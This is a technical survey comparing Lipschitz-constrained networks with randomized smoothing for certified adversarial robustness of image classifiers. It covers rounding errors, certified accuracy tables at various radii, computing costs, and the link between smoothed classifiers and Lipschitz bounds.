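| Data set | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified, verified program | Certified, GloRo's code | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
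| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

The verified program's certificates are sound, so at most 22 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were correctly classified but given invalid certificates using GloRo's Lipschitz bounds. The number may be zero, because the verified bounds are slightly too large.

The verified program cannot certify ImageNet networks because it handles only dense layers with ReLU and no bias terms. Tobler and colleagues leave convolutions to future work. Computing time also grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR images, so a dense first layer would take about 250 years on the same laptop.

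LiResNet's small matrices make the task more realistic. By the same scaling, its 12 blocks would take about six weeks if someone extended the proofs to convolutions and to the rounding of Fourier coefficients. Even then, the specification would describe a network that calculates with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own program.

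### Series, Newton steps and padding

Layers that are exactly orthogonal need no estimate of their norm. SOC, however, computes a matrix exponential from a truncated series. For a rotation by 1 radian, stopping after the A² term gives a map that scales vectors by a factor of 1.118, compared with 0.972 after A³ and 1.0009 after A⁵. The layer can therefore slightly exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1, as Lai and colleagues note, citing earlier work.

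LOT finds a matrix square root by Newton's method. Lai and colleagues report that with a common random initialization, the result was still not orthogonal after 50 steps, five times the recommended number. They measured the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, which shows a failure of orthogonality but not whether the largest value exceeds 1. In exact arithmetic, the largest value stays at or below 1 if the starting matrix has a norm of at most 1, because each step maps a squared singular value x to x(3 − x)²/4, which is then also at most 1. Stopping early would therefore waste some margin without invalidating certificates. However, rounding errors can break this bound, and they probably contribute to the lack of orthogonality after 50 steps.

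Fourier-based methods carry a different risk because they assume that a convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, while most networks pad the edges with zeros, which can change the norm. Delattre and colleagues measured the norm of one ResNet-18 layer as 4.39 with wrapping and 4.41 with zeros, so the wrapped value would be too low to safely bound the norm of the zero-padded layer.

BRO layers avoid the problem by adding a border of zeros to the map before applying the wrapped convolution. On most data sets the layers then remove the border, but on ImageNet Lai and colleagues keep it because this preserves more information. The certificate remains valid in both cases because neither adding zeros nor discarding values can increase the distance between two inputs.

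BRO and CHORD layers need no iterative approximation, but they do invert or factorize matrices, and rounding errors grow when the columns of a matrix are nearly dependent. One matrix multiplication after training is enough to check a layer. Since ‖W‖² = ‖WᵀW‖, the triangle inequality gives

‖W‖² ≤ 1 + ‖WᵀW − I‖,

and the Frobenius norm provides an upper limit for the last term.

### Rounding in LipNeXt

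LipNeXt's matrices drift from orthogonality during each epoch and are repaired at the end of it, but the drift has little effect on the finished network. In the algorithm as Hu and colleagues print it, the last repair comes one step before training ends, so at most one approximate update follows it.

The number format matters more. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. If the errors behave like random ones, rounding the weights of an orthogonal matrix raises its norm to about 1.002. With two matrices in each of 32 blocks, the product bound would be about 1.15 instead of 1. The true Lipschitz constant would be much closer to 1, because the matrices' directions of greatest stretch are unlikely to line up, but a proof can't be based on that.

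Rounding the image is an even bigger problem for a proof. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, converting a 224 × 224 photograph to bfloat16 moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.33, more than twice the certified radius of 36/255. Rounding can therefore move two images that differ by less than 36/255 farther apart than that. The errors would rarely point in a harmful direction by chance, but an attacker could in principle look for pixels just below a rounding threshold and raise them slightly to cross it.

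Rounding errors in the common 32-bit format are about 65,000 times smaller than in bfloat16 and are negligible at either of the usual radii. Hu and colleagues state that they trained in bfloat16 but don't say which format they used to compute certified accuracy. Running the final evaluation in 32 bits would take little extra time.

### Which ImageNet results depend on what

None of the ImageNet results in the previous sections come from SOC or LOT networks. The others depend on different parts of the calculation:

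| Network | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Where an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 35.0% at 36/255, 14.2% at ε = 1 | Power iteration in all the convolutions |
| CHORD LiResNet | 38.3% at 36/255 | Power iteration in the convolutions, rounding in the dense layers |
| BRONet | 40.7% at 36/255 | Power iteration in the first seven convolutions, rounding in the other layers |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.2% at 36/255, 22.4% at ε = 1 | Rounding, if the evaluation used bfloat16 |

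There is no evidence that any of these figures is wrong, and moderate errors would not change them much. If power iteration understated the norm of each of LiResNet's 12 blocks by 1%, an image would need a computed radius of 40.6/255 to be safe at 36/255. In Lai and colleagues' results for CHORD LiResNet without generated images, certified accuracy falls by 10.2 points between 36/255 and 72/255, so the correction would lower it by about 1.3 points. That is small compared with 35% but more than the half point separating LipNeXt from BRONet, so numerical errors could affect close rankings more than the general level of the results.

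### Accuracy under attack

A sound certificate can still fail to cover many inputs on which the network is robust. Lai and colleagues attacked the medium-sized BRONet with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. The network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, as with GloRo's networks.

| Accuracy of BRONet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
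|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.1% | 54.3% | 41.0% |
| Certified at 36/255 | 69.9% | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Under attack at 36/255 | 76.1% | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| Certified at 72/255 | 55.3% | 28.7% | 19.7% |
| Under attack at 72/255 | 69.7% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| Certified at 108/255 | 40.4% | 19.4% | 12.3% |
| Under attack at 108/255 | 62.6% | 35.5% | 27.5% |

At 36/255, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is six to seven points, compared with about ten or eleven for GloRo's networks in 2021. The gap widens quickly with the radius. On CIFAR-10, certified images make up 92% of those still classified correctly under attack at 36/255, but only 65% at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, the share falls from 80% to 45%.

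The attack needs two to two and a half times the certified radius to bring accuracy down to the certified level. On CIFAR-10, BRONet certifies 69.9% of the images at 36/255 and still classifies 69.7% correctly under attack at 72/255. The figures for CIFAR-100 are similar, and on Tiny-ImageNet the corresponding attack radius is about 93/255. Part of the gap between the two radii is slack in the certificate, and the rest may be due to harmful perturbations that the attack failed to find.

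The gap between certified robustness and robustness to attacks nearly disappears on a very small problem. Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of their MNIST network's predictions at ε = 0.3, counting both correct and incorrect predictions. Their attacks failed to change 97.46%, only 1.72 percentage points more.

Neither Lai and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report attacks on their ImageNet networks, but robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which limits how much the certificates can understate it. BRONet classifies 52.3% of ImageNet correctly and certifies 40.7% at 36/255, so its robust accuracy at that radius is at most 11.6 points higher than its certified accuracy. For the largest LipNeXt at ε = 1, the limit is 18.6 points. On the three smaller data sets, 51 to 60% of the images that were classified correctly but not certified at 36/255 withstood the attack. If the same held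 on ImageNet, about 59 to 70 of every 1,000 images would withstand the attack on BRONet without being certified.

### Corners in the decision boundary

Some of the slack would remain even with the network's exact Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that the best possible certificate is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, which has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. Wherever a network's margin rises less steeply than its Lipschitz constant allows, the certificate is smaller than that distance.

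Leino argued in 2023 that piecewise-linear networks cannot avoid this and need extra capacity to come close. A network is piecewise linear if it consists of linear layers and activations such as ReLU, MinMax or the absolute value. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and has a constant slope within each.

Suppose one class occupies the quarter of a plane where both coordinates are negative. A point (a, b) with positive coordinates belongs to the other class, and the nearest boundary point is the corner, at distance √(a² + b²). Suppose also that the margin has Lipschitz constant 1 and is zero at the corner. For the certificate to equal the distance at some point, the margin must rise with slope 1 along the whole line from the corner to that point, so its gradient must point along that line. Each direction out of the corner therefore needs a different gradient.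 A piecewise-linear margin has only finitely many gradients, so its certificate can equal the distance along only finitely many of these lines.

The network can still come close to the distance. The largest of the three numbers a, b and (a + b)/√2 is a piecewise-linear function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It matches the distance at angles of 0°, 45° and 90° and is up to 7.6% too small in between. Using five evenly spaced directions instead of three reduces the largest shortfall to 1.9%, and using nine reduces it to 0.5%. But at a corner where the boundary bends in many dimensions, the number of pieces needed to keep the shortfall within 5% grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The network needs this capacity in addition to what it needs to place the boundary correctly.

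This is consistent with Leino and colleagues' theorem that a global Lipschitz constant can certify as much as local ones, because the function in their proof is built from distances and a piecewise-linear network can only approximate it. The accuracy lost to this approximation on photographs depends on how many of them lie opposite such corners, which the argument does not establish.

The original LiResNet is piecewise linear, but BRONet and LipNeXt are not, because their ℓ2-norm pooling directly computes √(a² + b²), the distance in the example. Norm pooling slightly raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet, but Lai and colleagues did not test whether its curved shape was the reason.

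## Comparison with randomized smoothing at equal radii

Randomized smoothing certified ImageNet classifiers at full resolution in 2019, four years before LiResNet, and its certified accuracy is still much higher. But it needs thousands of passes through a network for each certificate, and there is a small probability that the certificate is false. Papers on the two methods usually report accuracy at different radii, so their results often can't be compared directly.

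### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. For an image x, g predicts the class that f returns most often on noisy copies x + η. The noise η is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel value.

This noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.25, the standard deviation is 64 grey levels per pixel value. The noise on a 224 × 224 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, nearly 700 times the radius 36/255. A small shift of x hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote much.

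Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much the vote can change. Suppose f returns class A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ. The base classifier that loses the most votes for A has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Even for this worst base classifier, the share of votes for A after the perturbation is

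Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds ½, which means that ‖δ‖ must be smaller than

σΦ⁻¹(p).

This is the certified radius. It depends only on the noise level and the share of votes, so f can be any function. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also gives the matching upper bound on the share, with a plus sign in place of the minus.

Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius follows from p alone, but for a particular base classifier, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true robust radius. For example, if inputs are one-dimensional, σ = 1, and f returns class B between −0.6 and 0.6 and class A everywhere else, then class A wins the vote at every input and g never changes its prediction. But at x = 0, class A gets only 54.9% of the votes, which certifies a radius of 0.12.

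For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent class as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound on p, which exceeds the true value with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above ½, it returns the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

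If the classifier assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to the candidate class, the lower bound on that class's probability is about 98.9%. Φ⁻¹ of this bound is 2.29, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.57. At the same noise level, a radius of 36/255 would need only about 71% of the copies.

### How the number of samples limits the radius

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, but a finite sample can never show that p equals 1. If all n copies vote for the same class, the best lower bound on p is α^(1/n), because a class with that share would win all n votes with probability α. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, so no image can get a radius larger than 3.81σ.

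| Noisy copies | Failure probability α | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.000001 | 3.64σ | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| 218,000 | 0.001 | 4.00σ | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A classifier with σ = 0.25 therefore certifies nothing at ε = 1 with 100,000 copies, however good it is. Raising the cap to 5σ would take about 24 million copies, so the usual remedy is more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize. Papers typically test σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and report the best of the three at each radius.

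### Teaching the base classifier to handle noise

The radius formula holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean photographs classifies noisy ones poorly. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the ImageNet images when training their ResNet-50. It reached a certified accuracy of 49% at ε = 0.5 and 37% at ε = 1.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) kept the same certificate and architecture but changed the training. It used gradients computed from noisy copies of each image to find perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier, then trained the base classifier on noisy versions of the perturbed images. This raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

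*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) required no new training. It used two publicly available models, a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy and an image classifier to label the result. Together they form the base classifier, so Cohen and colleagues' certificate applies unchanged. This method certified 71.1% of ImageNet at ε = 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 54.3% at ε = 1 with σ = 0.5.

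Carlini and colleagues removed the noise in one step rather than the usual many steps. Using many steps produced sharper images but sometimes added details that belonged to another class. They attribute their weaker results at large radii, where the noise is strongest, to the same tendency. At ε = 3 they certified 13.1% of images, while the best earlier method certified more than 20%.

Later work has built on this approach. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images used to train the classifier. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) guide the denoising according to the input and report higher clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues also list DensePure (2022), another diffusion method, among the improvements to smoothing. Carlini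 and colleagues' figures are therefore a conservative benchmark for smoothing in 2026.

### Certified accuracy by radius

Smoothing papers rarely report certified accuracy at 36/255, but their figures at larger radii give a lower bound, because a model that certifies an image at one radius also certifies it at every smaller radius. Clean accuracy gives an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 has 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 82.8% clean accuracy, so its certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 lies between those two figures.

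In the table, "≥" marks a lower bound obtained in this way, and "history" marks results that later ones have surpassed. Cohen and colleagues' first entry uses a figure from their conference abstract, 59% at a radius of 57/255. The ensemble, which combines several base classifiers, had the best results at radii 0.5 and 1 among the earlier smoothing methods that Carlini and colleagues list.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 0.5 | 1 |
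|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lipschitz networks** | | | | | |
| LiResNet, 2023 (history) | 35.0% | – | – | – | 14.2% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images, 2025 | 40.7% | – | 21.6% | – | – |
| LipNeXt trained for 36/255, 2026 | 41.2% | – | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt trained for ε = 1, 2026 | ≥ 22.4% | ≥ 22.4% | ≥ 22.4% | ≥ 22.4% | 22.4% |
| **Randomized smoothing** | | | | | |
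| Training with noise, 2019 (history) | ≥ 59% | ≥ 49% | ≥ 49% | 49% | 37% |
| Adversarial training, 2019 (history) | ≥ 56% | ≥ 56% | ≥ 56% | 56% | ≥ 38.2% |
| Ensemble, 2022 (history) | ≥ 57.0% | ≥ 57.0% | ≥ 57.0% | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | ≥ 71.1% | ≥ 71.1% | ≥ 71.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% |

At 36/255, smoothing leads LipNeXt by at least 29.9 points. Hu and colleagues published no LipNeXt figures for 72/255 and 108/255, but the lead at these radii is about as large or larger, because the network trained for 36/255 cannot certify more than 41.2% of the images at a larger radius and the one trained for ε = 1 classifies only 41.0% correctly. At ε = 1, where both methods have direct figures, smoothing leads by 31.9 points.

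Smoothing also certifies more images at ε = 1 (54.3%) than the best Lipschitz network does at 36/255 (41.2%), although the radius is seven times as large.

A tighter Lipschitz bound could not close the gap, because certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is 41.0% for the LipNeXt trained for ε = 1. Carlini and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 77.1% and certifies 70% of its correct predictions at ε = 1, compared with 55% for LipNeXt. If LipNeXt also certified 70% of its correct predictions, its certified accuracy would still be only about 29%. About four fifths of the gap therefore comes from LipNeXt's lower clean accuracy.

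### Pretraining and model size

Carlini and colleagues' classifier was trained on a larger set of images than ImageNet's usual training set, while LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone. However, the largest LipNeXt is bigger than the smoothed system, with two billion parameters compared with 552 million for the diffusion model and 305 million for the classifier.

The older smoothing results show that most of the gap would remain without extra data. The ensemble certified 44.6% at ε = 1 using only ImageNet, 22 points more than LipNeXt. Even Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, was 15 points ahead of LipNeXt at ε = 1 and at least 18 points ahead at 36/255. Extra data and larger models could thus explain at most about 10 of the 32 points at ε = 1.

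Carlini and colleagues tested how pretraining affects certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. A classifier pretrained on other photographs reached 63.0% at ε = 0.5, and one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%. Briefly training both on denoised CIFAR-10 images reduced the difference from 7.3 points to 1.7. Salman and colleagues also found a limited benefit from pretraining. It raised their CIFAR-10 result from 58% to 62% at ε = 0.5 and left it at 38% at ε = 1.

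The gap between smoothing and Lipschitz networks is much smaller on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The table compares a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt, trained using generated images, to Carlini and colleagues' best classifier at σ = 0.25. The ranges for smoothing come from that classifier's published figures at radii of 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
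| LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Diffusion denoising | 91.2% | 79.3–91.2% | 65.5–79.3% | 65.5–79.3% |

Linear interpolation between the published figures suggests that smoothing leads on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points at 36/255, 9 at 72/255 and 14 at 108/255. At the smallest radius, Lipschitz networks have nearly caught up on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they remain at least 30 points behind.

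In principle, the higher resolution of ImageNet can help Lipschitz networks as much as it helps smoothing. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each 2 × 2 square of pixels before classification halves the noise. At twice the resolution, a classifier can therefore tolerate twice the noise, which doubles the certified radius. The same averaging has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so putting it in front of a Lipschitz network also doubles the radius.

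### Test subsets and the choice of noise level

Cohen et al. and Salman et al. each certified only 500 ImageNet images, and Carlini et al. certified 1,000. The 95% margin of error is about ±3 points for a result of 54.3% on 1,000 random images and about ±4 points for Cohen et al.'s 37% on 500. It would be ±0.4 points for a result of 22.4% on the full set of 50,000. These margins matter when comparing two smoothing methods but are small next to a gap of 32 points.

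Choosing the best noise level for each radius also raises smoothing's figures slightly. The classifier with σ = 0.25 reaches 71.1% at ε = 0.5 but certifies nothing at ε = 1. The classifier with σ = 0.5 reaches 67.8% at ε = 0.5 and 54.3% at ε = 1, so using it for both radii lowers the first figure by only 3.3 points. LipNeXt's figures also come from a separate network trained for each radius, whereas Carlini and colleagues changed only the noise level, since one diffusion model can remove different amounts of noise.

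### How much false certificates matter

With α = 0.001, an image that is not robust at the stated radius has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being certified. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that turns reported accuracy into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy of the test images. For their reported 49%, the bound is 48.0% at 99.9% confidence. The correction would lower Carlini and colleagues' 54.3% to 53.7% at the same α, so false certificates explain almost none of the gap.

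Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because any individual certificate could be false, and that lowering the probability of this takes many more noisy copies. But when all the copies agree, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed for the same radius. If the number stays at 100,000, the largest possible radius falls by about 5% instead. The probability never reaches zero but can be made as low as an application reasonably requires.

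Deterministic certificates can also be wrong in practice, because rounding can invalidate them. Randomized smoothing is less exposed to errors inside the network because its theorem covers any base function, including the one the network computes after rounding. However, the program still has to generate the noise and add it to the image accurately.

### Computing time and use in practice

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on one GPU. At that speed, the full validation set would take about two months, while the original LiResNet finished it in less than a minute. Carlini and colleagues cut the number of noisy copies of each image to 10,000 but used much larger models. They report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32, which comes to about four hours per certificate, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds are for a whole batch.

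*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a local linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If smoothing takes 10,000 forward passes, a tenfold speedup would still leave the equivalent of 1,000, while a Lipschitz network needs one.

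Using a smoothed classifier takes less computation than certifying it, because finding which class wins the vote requires fewer noisy copies of the image than measuring that class's share precisely. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs in 0.15 seconds each, with 65% accuracy. The program abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An operator could certify a test set once to measure how robust the classifier is, and then classify new images with only 100 copies each.

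Randomized smoothing predicts with a short vote over noisy copies of the image, but its certificate only guarantees that the right class would win a vote over infinitely many copies. Near the edge of the certified radius, that class's lead can be tiny. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could push an image there and make the program abstain most of the time. A Lipschitz network computes its prediction exactly in one pass, up to rounding, so an attacker cannot prevent it from returning the right class within the certified radius.

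A Lipschitz network is preferable when every incoming image needs its own certificate within milliseconds, or when the same input must always produce the same answer. Brau and colleagues likewise consider smoothing's heavy computation and probabilistic guarantee serious obstacles to using it. Smoothing is preferable when accuracy matters most and slow certification is acceptable, for instance when auditing a classifier before release. It also works with existing models, so it benefits as ordinary image classifiers improve. Carlini and colleagues used a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean photographs, and smoothing with σ = 0.25 lowered this by only about 6 points.

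### A smoothed classifier is a Lipschitz function

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks look like rival approaches, but an exact smoothed classifier has a Lipschitz constant too. Let p_c(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to class c, and define the score of the class as

s_c(x) = Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)).

Salman and colleagues proved that this score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is.

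The proof asks how fast p_c can change when x moves in some direction u of length 1. Let h equal 1 wherever f returns class c and 0 elsewhere, and let Z be a vector of independent standard normal variables. The rate of change is

(1/σ) · E[h(x + σZ) · (Z · u)],

where E is the average over the noise. With the share p_c fixed, this average is largest when h is 1 exactly where Z · u is largest. This is the same flat boundary as in Cohen and colleagues' proof. The rate is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_c is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c)). By the chain rule, the slope of the score is the product of the two, in which the φ terms cancel and leave 1/σ.

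The smoothing certificate is then an ordinary margin certificate. The difference between two such scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, so class B cannot overtake class A within a radius of

(s_A − s_B)/(2/σ) = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is Cohen and colleagues' general formula. Their program sets p_B = 1 − p_A, the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to one other class. The radius then becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

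The shares p_c are themselves Lipschitz functions, with a constant of about 0.80/σ, but they cannot exceed 1. Without the transformation Φ⁻¹, even a unanimous vote would therefore certify a radius of only 0.63σ, or 0.16 with σ = 0.25. Φ⁻¹ removes this limit by stretching the scale near 0 and 1, where the shares change slowly.

Functions with a small global Lipschitz constant can therefore certify far more of ImageNet than any existing Lipschitz network does. If someone could compute Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier exactly at σ = 0.5, its scores s_c would have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, and the margin certificate would cover at least 54% of the images at ε = 1, apart from sampling error. Leino and colleagues' theorem showed only that suitable functions exist, whereas the smoothed classifier is built from trained models and works on images outside their training data.

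The main obstacle for Lipschitz networks must be how people build and train them, including the choice of training data. Wrong labels and photographs with several objects cannot be the main obstacle, because smoothed classifiers face them too.

The argument does not show that a network of practical size can match the smoothed classifier in a single pass. The exact smoothed classifier averages over noise in 150,528 dimensions, so its Lipschitz constant is small even though its base network's may be very large. A Lipschitz network must keep the product of its layers' constants small, which is a much stricter requirement. Training a large LipNeXt to reproduce a smoothed classifier's scores would be one direct test. If it failed even on the training images, the cause would be the architecture or the optimizer. If it succeeded on those but failed on new images, it would probably need more data.
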